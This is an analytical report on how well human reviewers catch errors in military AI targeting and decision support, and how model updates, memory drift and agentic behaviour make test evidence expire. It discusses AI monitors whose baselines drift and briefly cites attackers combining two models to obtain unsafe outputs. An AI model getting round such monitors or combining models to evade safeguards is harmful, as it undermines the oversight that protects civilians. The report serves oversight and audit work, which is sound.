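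Those percentages seem to understate how often people changed their answers when the AI contradicted them. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 519 in total. The paper analyses 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If first answers were about as accurate as during practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians), then when the AI contradicted a right answer, cadets changed it about 11 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent. This estimate is rough, but it puts the gap between cadets and civilians wider than the reported percentages do.

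The same counting problem undermines the paper's other main result, that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Among cadets, the paper reports aversion in 44.4 per cent of rounds and bias in 3.9 per cent. But a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would apparently count as averse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of reliance on AI in science questions and medical diagnosis, avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and auditors should do the same.

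Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and courses on AI explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task before they received any advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

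Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that it had not. Civilians hardly responded to the description. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Users could respond in the same way to an old certificate for software that has since changed.

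*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and others, is the study closest to real targeting. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting system that armed forces have used in practice. The study reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Another of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), objects that commentators often assert automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence. The objection is fair, and the result should lower confidence that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes.

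People who trust AI less do not necessarily catch its errors. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), both experiments compared strikes recommended by an AI with strikes recommended by human analysts, and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If the comment is right, the experiments measured how the source of a recommendation affects approval. A person who trusts AI less might refuse the mistaken strikes, or might refuse more strikes of every kind, like the reviewer in the earlier example who picked 40 files at random.

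Although the Israeli findings also seem to conflict with press accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza, both could be accurate, since people who consider one scenario carefully in a study may stop doing so by their hundredth file of the day.

Most of these experiments last minutes, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant in a simulated command post for three months. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the assistant then advised the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

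Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The shares are almost equal, but with groups this small, a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction remains possible. Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study cannot measure errors. It suggests that advice can shift judgements about civilian lives, the kind of decision that is hardest to score in seeded tests.

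Experiments with more senior officers have concentrated on attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. An officer can report moderate trust and still miss a wrong recommendation or reject a sound one, so survey answers about trust cannot replace measuring how often officers catch wrong recommendations.

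### Experience, time pressure and reliability

Professional experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors were wrong 66.0 per cent of the time and members of the public 75.5 per cent. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made fewer errors on the same questions. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant passages, the tutors no longer had a significant advantage.

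General familiarity with AI has less support as a safeguard. Kahn and colleagues found no significant effect of AI background after controlling for whether participants were cadets. They modeled the effect as linear, so they could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn reported. Even so, an auditor should not accept a course on how AI works as evidence that analysts can spot a misidentified vehicle.

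There is less evidence on time pressure than its prominence in policy debate suggests. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined a shorter time limit with better-hidden aircraft, and they always came last, so the effect could be due to haste, lack of information or fatigue. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final image for as long as they liked, and people still gave way in most disagreements. More time probably helps only when people can do something with it, such as replay a video. None of these experiments reproduced a growing queue of files, so they provide little evidence about workload.

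People made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera cited by Kahn and colleagues. This may be partly because each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem like a waste of effort. *The Development of Overtrust* incorporates this into a scenario in which a robot feeds a cat while the cat's owner is on holiday. The owner can call home to check, but must give up a jungle trip to do so. The robot fails only after a run of successful feedings.

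Even a fully alert reviewer, not only a bored one, could catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.8, like the one who read the files in the earlier example, might set the threshold of suspicion to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the best threshold catches about 37 per cent of the errors. If the developers cut the error rate to 1 per cent, most files that look suspicious will be sound, so the best threshold is much higher and catches only about 5 per cent of the errors.

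The better system is still safer overall, because the number of errors that get past the reviewer falls from about 630 to 95 in every 10,000 recommendations. But the reviewer now stops only 5 out of 100 errors, so a commander cannot rely on human review to catch the system's remaining errors. To catch about a third of them again, the reviewer would have to treat a missed error as roughly ten times as bad as a needless refusal. That weighting is easy to justify when an error could kill a family, but a reviewer may not apply it unless the commander sets it and accepts the extra refusals.

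Reviewers can adjust to a system's reliability only if they learn how reliable it is. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that experiments on trust typically let participants learn how well they and the machine are doing. In one design, people sorted items from a production line and then saw whether each item was faulty. But an analyst who identifies a target may wait weeks to learn whether the identification was correct, or may never find out. In the meantime, the analyst has to judge the system by its reputation and the lack of complaints.

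### Which remedies help people catch errors

To raise the share of machine errors that people catch, a remedy must help them when the machine is wrong. Many studies instead report an average gain over all cases, which can come entirely from people accepting correct advice more often.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results separately for questions an AI model got right and questions it got wrong. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer. They did not show this pattern of over-reliance, but on the questions the model had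 got right, they scored about 25 points lower than people who saw its two answers and roughly 8 points lower than people with no help.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several displays for human raters and reported the results as odds. The table below converts those odds for a rater who, without help, would be right 70 per cent of the time on the items the model got wrong.

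| What the rater saw | Change in the odds of a right answer | Accuracy, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, evidence and reasoning | −54% | 52% |
| Judgement, evidence, reasoning and confidence | −47% | 55% |
| Judgement and confidence | −30% | 62% |
| Judgement alone, or displays without a judgement | −16% to −29%, not significant | 62% to 66% |

The two displays with the most supporting material reduced people's ability to find errors the most. Adding a confidence figure to the evidence and reasoning made little difference, and that difference could be due to chance. The results in the last two rows are more similar than their labels imply, since −30 per cent was just within the usual threshold for statistical significance and −29 per cent was just outside it. These results suggest that showing more supporting material does not necessarily help people find errors.

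Explaining a machine's advice does not always change how well people use it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, using an AI's recommendations and a language model's analysis of them. The analysis had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance compared with showing the recommendation alone, whether people read it piece by piece or all at once.

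*Black Box Warfare* is more favourable to explanations, reporting that they reduced algorithm aversion and made personnel evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Reducing aversion is useful when officers are refusing sound recommendations, but it would do harm if the system labelled a school bus as a troop carrier and gave plausible reasons. Before counting explanations as a safeguard, a force would have to test them on wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

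Another common proposal is to ask for a person's judgement before showing them the machine's. The experiments on aircraft and drone strikes both did this. Holbrook and colleagues recorded each participant's answer first, and most people still abandoned it when the robot gave a different answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so the practice may have reduced deference somewhat, but it did not prevent it.

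Other remedies require people to think before they accept an answer. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, such measures reduced excessive trust in AI advice about healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues cite this experiment and suggest that giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, might also work for lethal decisions.

The form of the exercise also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forms on people checking an AI's writing plans and drafts. People whose exercise was about the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those given a "what if" exercise overlooked them most often. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1), and no other pair of methods differed reliably. A unit that adds a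 compulsory 30-second wait should therefore specify what the reviewer must do during it, such as naming the observation that would prove the label wrong.

Training remains the least tested remedy. The comparison of cadets and civilians cannot isolate the effect of training, because the groups differed in many ways besides their courses. A force could learn more by randomly choosing half the analysts on a course to practise on the system's real errors, then giving all of them the same seeded test a month later.

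Some changes raise confidence without improving judgement. In the drone experiments, participants' confidence rose by 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though its advice was random. In the second experiment, people who deferred to the robot became slightly more confident, from 50 to 54 points, while accuracy fell sharply in trials where the robot disagreed. Reviewers' reports that they feel more confident with a new display are therefore poor evidence that it improves their judgement.

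### From the laboratory to an audit

About half the advice was wrong in the aircraft and drone experiments, and the AI systems in *Adjust for Trust* were wrong 29 to 36 per cent of the time. None of these rates can stand in for the rate in a real headquarters, where a system may err far less often. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer who catches 37 per cent of errors when one recommendation in ten is wrong might catch only 5 per cent when one in a hundred is wrong. An exercise with many seeded errors can therefore greatly overstate how well reviewers will catch errors in routine work. Auditors should vary the share of errors between exercises and report sensitivity alongside the catch rate.

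The sessions were also short, and little was at stake. The median cadet finished the aircraft survey in 12 minutes, for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. Real danger might make an analyst more careful, or more willing to accept any warning that could save a friendly unit. The Australian Army Research Centre has moved closer to real conditions with simulations that record whether participants shoot, whereas earlier studies relied on surveys. Even in these simulations, nobody is at risk, and participants cannot choose to wait for another source.

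Kahn and colleagues also note that their experiment could detect people following a wrong recommendation, but not people failing to act because the system gave no alert. If software omits a hospital from the map of protected sites, for example, the reviewer has no label to question. An audit should therefore deliberately include cases where the system omits something important, as well as cases where it gives wrong advice.

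The experiments still show that certain safeguards can fail. Participants in the drone experiments held the final decision, had recorded their own view and could take as long as they wished, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong. Most still gave way to random advice when it contradicted them, so finding the same arrangements in a headquarters is not evidence that reviewers there judge independently. An auditor also cannot assume that reviewers lean towards accepting advice, because the Israeli personnel were reluctant to accept the machine's recommendations. To find out, the auditor has to test the unit's own reviewers on their own system, using both sound recommendations they might wrongly refuse and bad ones they might approve.

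## Why test results expire when systems, users or conditions change

A unit that tests its reviewers in March learns how they worked with that month's software, data and weather, all of which may be different by September. Drift is a change in a system's behaviour or accuracy after testing, because its data, surroundings or stored information have changed. Evidence currency is the assumption that a past test result still describes the system in use today. Version control is the usual way to protect that assumption. Testers approve a release, the developer freezes it, and nobody tests again until the next release. This suits a program that calculates an aircraft's range from a fixed formula, but it works less well for AI decision support because a version number does not record most of the things that affect a reviewer.

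### What can change after a test

Suppose ten analysts in a headquarters catch 75 per cent of the seeded errors in a March exercise. In April the developer installs a new model, identified by a new version number. The new model makes different mistakes, so what the analysts learned about the old model's weak points may no longer help them.

The settings around a model can change even when the model does not. Many systems give a language model written instructions, called a prompt, and connect it to tools such as map databases. An administrator might edit the prompt so that the system displays one identification per vehicle instead of three, which removes the alternatives that used to make analysts hesitate. The administrator might also lower the minimum confidence score for putting a vehicle on the target list from 80 to 60 per cent. If that doubles the list, an analyst who had six minutes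 to review each vehicle now has three.

Data feeds change too. If jamming grounds one of two drones, the software may keep labelling vehicles from the remaining camera, and an analyst unaware of the loss may assume that two sensors still agree. Adding a feed can also mislead. If the new source only repeats reports from an old one, the analyst sees two confirmations where there is only one.

The enemy also adapts. Crews who discover that the software recognises tanks by their outline will cover their tanks with nets or build decoys. Snow also changes outlines, and reportedly reduced the accuracy of Project Maven. After such changes, analysts who learned in the desert which of the software's labels to doubt may distrust the wrong ones.

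If a tenth of the analysts leave each month, and new and experienced analysts are equally likely to go, only about 53 per cent of those who took the March test will still be there in September. Those who stay may have lost the habit of opening a second source.

Human habits can change the model itself. The AutoPractices Project expects systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use, as they collect new data and retrain on it. If the developer treats analysts' approvals as correct labels, the next model trains on every error the analysts missed and may repeat it with more confidence. The project therefore recommends closer monitoring and additional reviews for systems that continue learning after deployment.

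### How a more accurate model can let more errors through

An update that makes a model more accurate can still make the analysts and model together less accurate. Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 images, all of them taken in snow. The analysts know this and check snowy images carefully. A new model mislabels only 150, but most of those were taken in clear weather, when the analysts have learned to check less carefully.

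| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Errors in snow | 200 | 40 |
| Errors in clear weather | 0 | 110 |
| Snow errors that analysts catch | 150 | 30 |
| Clear-weather errors that analysts catch | 0 | 11 |
| Errors that pass | 50 | 109 |

The number of uncaught errors has more than doubled, although the analysts are no worse at their job. They still catch 75 per cent of the errors in snow, but 110 of the new model's 150 errors occur in clear weather, where the analysts catch only 11. Their overall catch rate has therefore fallen from 75 to 27 per cent. If all 150 errors had been in snow, the same analysts would have missed about 38. To return to the old total of 50 uncaught errors, they would have to catch 70 of the clear-weather errors.

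*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) demonstrated this problem experimentally. Participants made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. At first the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time, and participants gradually learned its "error boundary", the kinds of case in which it failed. At the 75th decision, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. Team performance improved when the new version's errors fitted what participants had learned. Performance fell when the new version, though more accurate overall, made errors in cases where participants had come to trust the classifier.

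Their compatibility measure expresses how much of the old model's reliability survives an update:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the snow example, the old model was right on 800 images. If it also got all 40 of the new model's snow errors wrong, the new model misclassifies only 110 of those 800 images, all in clear weather. Compatibility is then 690 / 800, or about 86 per cent. When Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields, they found that training on more data made classifiers more accurate but could leave compatibility surprisingly low.

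They proposed changing how developers train the new version. Training normally minimises a measure of error called the loss, L. Their method minimises L + λD, where D counts the loss only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily to penalise new errors. A higher λ preserves more of what users know about the system but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting updates to individual users. Across eight variants, the average improvement ranged from about −6 to +10 per cent. Personal versions would also cause problems in a headquarters, because two analysts might see different labels for the same vehicle.

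Measuring compatibility between the old and new models gives a useful warning, but it cannot replace a test of the users. The measure weights a new error on an empty field the same as one on a school. It also rests on the assumption that people trusted the old model where it was right, which only a trial can check.

### Later evidence on updates

Later researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in real updates of openly available language models. In one example, the old version named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new version named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and each new version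 failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

They also tried to predict which answers would flip. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, measures of the difference between the two versions' probabilities were more often useful. No signal was best for every task, and combining several rarely helped. Some answers flipped on questions that had not been difficult for the old model, so testers cannot find every flip by rechecking its borderline cases. The models were small and were not tested on identifying military targets, but the results do not support releasing an update because its average score has risen.

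A small improvement does not guarantee safety either. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flips of more than 60 per cent in some language-model updates, with higher rates when the performance gain was smaller. The highest rates should be discounted somewhat, because tasks such as summarising use continuous scores, so even slight declines count. But the pattern arises partly because, for a given number of changed results, a smaller net gain means more new errors. The new model in the snow example corrected 160 old errors and introduced 110, a net gain of 50. If it had changed the same 270 results with no net gain, it would have introduced 135 errors.

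Users may not notice when a system changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to match portraits from the American Civil War with the help of a face-recognition model. Over eight rounds, the researchers switched at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. The older model returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20, and participants could see the counts. Participants still could not tell when the model had changed. They reported a change 57 per cent of the time when there had been one and 62 per cent of the time when there had not, though they did rate the newer model as more accurate.

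These participants were recruited online and usually saw a different portrait in each round. An analyst who uses one system every day might do better. Even so, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an update has not changed a system's behaviour. Users can also notice an update but misjudge its effect. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a related problem, in which users cannot understand how an update has changed a system.

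### Systems that change without an update

Testing each new release would still miss changes within a release. Richard and colleagues examine this problem in their August 2026 paper on agentic AI for command and control. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, selecting sources, using tools and sometimes passing tasks to other AI agents. The US Department of War launched an agentic AI programme, Agent Network, in June 2026.

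The researchers screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified the assumptions each practice relies on about the system under test. They found eight and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two proposals both "reassign a unit", but one removes the unit protecting the main attack |
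| Testers know the inputs in advance | The system selects which ships and aircraft to ask for data |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | An ally's system joins the network with its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Two staffs give the system the same problem and get different plans |
| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Stored information alters behaviour while the version stays the same |
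| The objective stays fixed | The system reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Supply, strike and surveillance plans each work alone but assume different timetables |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Proposals arrive faster than the officer can review them |

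Richard and colleagues say confidence in a system rests on a claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. A force might claim that its software keeps an accurate picture of ships in an area, and offer results from a sea trial as evidence. The argument has to explain why those results apply to the system now at sea. If the system has changed since the trial, the trial report can be accurate and still not support the claim.

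One of their scenarios shows how this happens without an update. A system maintains the picture of surrounding ships for a naval task group and carries it over from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside sensor observations without marking which is which. Suppose it receives a weak radar return at night and infers a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at dawn sees a fishing boat on the screen and cannot tell that nobody observed one. Later inferences may build on the first. The software version is the same as in the trial, so the usual rules do not require a new test.

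The officer's involvement has changed as well. In the trial, the display showed recent observations that a reviewer could check. Weeks later it shows an unknown mixture of observations and old guesses, so the same amount of checking achieves less. Freezing the memory would restore the trial conditions but remove the continuity between watches that the navy bought the system to provide.

The paper discusses several ways to detect such changes. Testers can keep a "frozen twin", a copy of the system as certified, and periodically give it a sample of the inputs the working system received. If their answers differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the stored information may be responsible. Testers can then alter parts of the memory while holding everything else constant, or compare the system with a version that has no memory. Recording the source and time of each stored item would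 make the cause easier to find, but developers seldom do this.

No available method supports a broad claim that an agentic system is reliable, so Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims. A force can specify the mission and conditions in which it trusts the system, examine both an answer and the steps that led to it, enforce rules that block certain actions, and state how much results vary between runs. Where uncertainty remains, the force should name who is responsible for it and set conditions under which the evidence expires.

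A narrow claim about the vehicle software can have a clear end point, unlike vague approval for "targeting support". For example, the claim might be that the current model, with two independent video feeds, mislabels no more than 5 per cent of armoured vehicles in daylight over snow-free farmland. It could lapse on 1 September, or earlier if snow falls or either feed fails, and a named officer would then have to withdraw it.

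The paper's argument is plausible, but its evidence for the weaknesses comes from descriptions of systems and test methods, not from tests of a military system. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. Many of the proposed remedies come from other industries or from recent research that nobody has tried in command and control. The paper calls human supervision the largest gap, because criteria for awareness, workload and time to intervene require studies of people, but it does not assess methods for testing that supervision. It can therefore help an auditor decide when evidence about the machine has expired, but not judge how well the machine's human reviewers are working.

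### A scheme for retesting

A force could check both the machine and its reviewers by combining continuous monitoring with audits at fixed intervals and retests after defined events. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. Monitoring rarely shows whether a decision was right. Scheduled audits can measure that, but may come months after a change. Retests can quickly follow a change, but only if someone foresaw that kind of change.

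Monitoring should compare current figures with a fixed reference from the last successful test. Suppose reviewers spend 240 seconds on each file in March and 2 per cent less each week after that. A monitor that compares each week with the one four weeks earlier measures a fall of about 8 per cent. If its alarm threshold is 10 per cent, it never raises an alarm, even though reviewers spend only 84 seconds per file after a year. Richard and colleagues warn of the same weakness in AI behaviour monitors that keep updating their baseline.

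An audit every three months could include a new seeded test. Thirty files with errors and thirty without, at six minutes each, would take an analyst six hours. If an analyst caught 75 per cent of the errors in March, the unit might investigate any later test in which they caught fewer than 18 of the 30. An analyst whose true catch rate was still 75 per cent would score that low about 2 per cent of the time. If the rate had fallen to 50 per cent, the test would detect the decline about four times in five. If it had fallen to 65 per cent, the test would miss the decline nearly four times in five. A passing score is therefore stronger evidence against a large decline than against a small one.

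The AutoPractices Project recommends deciding, before development even begins, how long people may use a system without reviewing, updating or retesting it. It also calls for continuous testing with independent audits, and for new training when a system changes. On updates, it asks for retests after "selected types" without listing them. A unit could start with a list like this:

| Trigger | What to test again |
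|---|---|
| New model or new training data | The model on old and recent cases, then reviewers on its new errors |
| Changed prompt, confidence threshold or display | Reviewers with the old and new settings, at the new workload |
| New or lost sensor, tool or allied system | The whole chain, including whether reviewers notice missing data |
| New theatre, season or enemy tactic | The model on fresh cases from those conditions, then reviewers |
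| A quarter of the reviewers are new | The newcomers, with the standard seeded test |
| Review time falls a fifth below the March figure | The existing reviewers, with new seeded cases |
| Answers diverge from the frozen twin | The stored information, then reviewers if the display has changed |

The thresholds of a quarter and a fifth are starting points that a unit would have to adjust. Richard and colleagues say that how much change should prompt a new test is a primary unresolved question. Setting the thresholds before a change is still better than setting them afterwards, when the staff who would have to stop using the system can argue that the change was small.

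The first test after an update is usually a regression test, in which testers run the same cases through the old and new versions to find what has become worse. They need to compare the results case by case and sort them by weather, because the average over the 1,000 images would show a gain of five percentage points and hide 110 new errors under clear skies. The test set also needs recent cases, since images from last summer can't be used to test how either version performs in snow.

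Changing one component can require retesting the whole system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who combined two AI models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although either model alone produced them less than 3 per cent of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack, the figures cannot be used to predict how often a command system would fail. But they show why approving a translation model and a targeting model separately provides little evidence of how the two will behave together.

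Some systems give different answers to identical inputs, so a single run before and after an update shows very little about the update's effect. If a system selects the right vehicle in 18 of 20 runs before the update and 15 of 20 after it, chance could easily explain the difference, but it almost certainly could not explain a drop from 180 of 200 to 150 of 200. Testers should hold the model, settings, tools and starting memory constant during these runs, or they will mistake the effects of a changed memory for ordinary variation. This problem is also common in research. Richard and colleagues cite a study which found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents reported improvements smaller than the normal variation between runs.

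Tests of users need this baseline as well. The snow example shows that a unit's catch rate can fall from 75 to 27 per cent when its analysts have not changed, though a commander may blame the fall on carelessness. To separate the causes, examiners can give the analysts two sets of recorded outputs, one from the old model and one from the new. If the analysts still catch 75 per cent of the old model's errors, they need to learn where the new model fails. If they now miss more of the old model's errors too, the cause is more likely to be fatigue, workload or lost skill. Recorded outputs also give every analyst the same test, even if the live system varies.

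The results can then improve the analysts' work. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies with 225 participants in which researchers told people how well a model performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could help people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. If a unit's regression test found errors in clear weather, the unit could tell its analysts before they used the new version, then run a seeded test to check whether this had helped.

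### Whether retesting would slow urgent fixes

The most serious objection to retesting is that a known fault stays in use until the test is finished. If a system labels ambulances as troop carriers and the developer has a correction, delaying it for a three-week retest could get people killed. Constant testing also takes analysts away from their work, and quarterly audits are too infrequent to keep up with an enemy who changes tactics every few days.

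Delaying an update to test it can prevent errors or prolong them, and nobody knows which before the test. Suppose the headquarters processes 1,000 images a week and the current version lets through 50 errors in that time. The update in the snow example would raise the weekly number to 109, so a three-week delay would prevent 177 additional errors. If a different update would reduce the number to 20, the same delay would let through 90 errors that the update would have stopped.

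Comparing the old and new models' labels can often supply much of the answer quickly. If there are only two possible labels, the models disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. In the snow example, they disagree on 270 of the 1,000 images. Checking these at six minutes each takes 27 hours, so four analysts could finish within one shift and find all 110 new errors. The comparison does not identify images that both models get wrong, and it does not test the users, but it could stop a harmful update within a day.

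Staged release limits the damage from anything this check misses. The headquarters could use the new model for a tenth of its images in the first week and the old one for the rest. About 56 errors would pass that week, compared with 109 if everyone switched at once. Second reviewers could examine all 100 images from the new model in ten hours. On average they would find 15 errors, 11 of them in clear weather, where the old model had made none.

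A unit also needs rollback, the ability to return to the previous version. Sheng and Lu tested a selective form that returns to the old model only the cases that the new one is most likely to handle worse. The method is a proof of concept, and its signals require access to a model's internal workings, which closed commercial models do not provide. A force that wants this option would have to secure that access in the contract, along with the right to keep the old version running.

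Rolling back an update is harder when the system has a memory. Reinstalling the old software does not remove what the new version stored or passed to other systems, and restoring an old copy of the memory discards valid information collected since. Richard and colleagues note that damage can accumulate before a correction reaches every copy of an item. Analysts who have just adjusted to the new model's errors must also readjust to the old one's. A unit should therefore rehearse a rollback with its staff before relying on one in an emergency.

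Scaling retests to risk would let minor changes go ahead without delay. Correcting a misspelt menu item needs no trial with analysts, but changing which vehicles count as hostile does. A force could also approve a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators allow for some medical devices. But somebody has to classify each update, and a developer under pressure to deliver has a reason to call it minor. The size of the accuracy gain is a poor guide, given the negative flips in *MUSCLE*, where the updated model gets wrong what the old one got right. It would be better to classify updates by what they can affect, such as the labels, the order of the target list, or the information on a reviewer's screen.

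For a fault as dangerous as the ambulance error, the commander may still have to install a correction before the full retest. An emergency approval could last 72 hours and require a second source for every identification. If the retest isn't complete by then, the unit would have to stop using the function or obtain a new approval from a higher commander. Auditors should count these renewals, because a unit that renews an emergency approval every three days is using an untested system.

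## What armed forces must test and what their trials have found

American and British rules already require parts of the retesting scheme described above, but they let each programme's managers set most of the numbers. The most detailed are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, meaning trials under realistic conditions to find out whether a system works for the forces that will use it. The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025.

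In the United States, instructions and manuals set the testing requirements for a military programme, and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing for test staff by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for example, advises on the engineering tests that come before operational ones.

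### The Pentagon's test manual

American law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether equipment suits typical military users. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational cybersecurity tests to include representative users, from operators to the help desk. A newer instruction overrides any conflicting part of it, according to *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024), a seminar at DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff.

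The manual's list of human-machine measures is close to the definition of human agency used earlier. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs as expected. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A seeded test would meet this second requirement well, but the manual does not require a catch rate, a false rejection rate or a pass mark, so a test team could also use a questionnaire.

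Two other measures on the list are less useful for judging reviewers. In the manual, "workload" means how much work the system can handle, not how many files an analyst can check before getting careless. Testers must also look for confidence between the user and the system, but participants in the drone experiments grew more confident when a robot agreed with them at random. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. These could detect overload, but their stated purpose is to inform the system's development.

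The manual requires the programme manager to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after the system enters service. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and identify which measures need re-evaluation as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Testers must help to detect drift promptly and support the ability to return to an earlier version.

The weakness is that the person who sets the triggers for retesting is also responsible for delivering the system on schedule. A manager could comply by ordering a retest after every new model or only after a change of hardware.

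The manual does more to keep testers independent of developers. Test organisations must withhold a set of data from the developer, just as examiners should keep seeded cases secret. The armed services' own test agencies run the trials separately from the programme office. This protects the test from the supplier's influence, but each agency still belongs to the service that wants the system.

The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers software that labels vehicles in drone video but not a language model that drafts a strike plan. General testing rules still apply to the language model, but they do not include the manual's list of human-machine measures.

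### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to language models as well as older techniques, and it names decision-support tools that develop courses of action. The directive separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, which makes it easy to see which steps an auditor could insist on.

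Project teams must involve users in testing, including tests of software updates and retrained systems. Tests of an updated model must cover both existing and new behaviour, so a developer could not release the model in the earlier snow example based only on its higher average. Staff must also monitor the system's performance and surroundings as often as they consider appropriate.

Every project must state where people are involved and who is accountable, and must re-examine both when the context of use changes. The directive requires acceptance criteria for human-factors requirements but does not set them, so one team could require analysts to catch 70 per cent of deliberately inserted errors while another requires only that they find the screen easy to read.

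Another provision is directly relevant to automation bias. When AI advises an operator, the team "should" identify the other sources of information available, to understand how much the AI influences the decision. This is only a recommendation, so a team can skip it if it has a reason.

Independent scrutiny is also optional, although large projects and those with significant ethical risk should have an independent ethics assurance mechanism. The executive board of each major defence organisation must send a yearly statement, based on auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior officials. Each organisation has also appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, and these officers oversee their own employers.

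The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development when it appeared. Outsiders have trouble checking progress because the second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is closed to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams on a military ethics site. Under the directive, a review is due at least every two years, and the deadline fell in November 2026.

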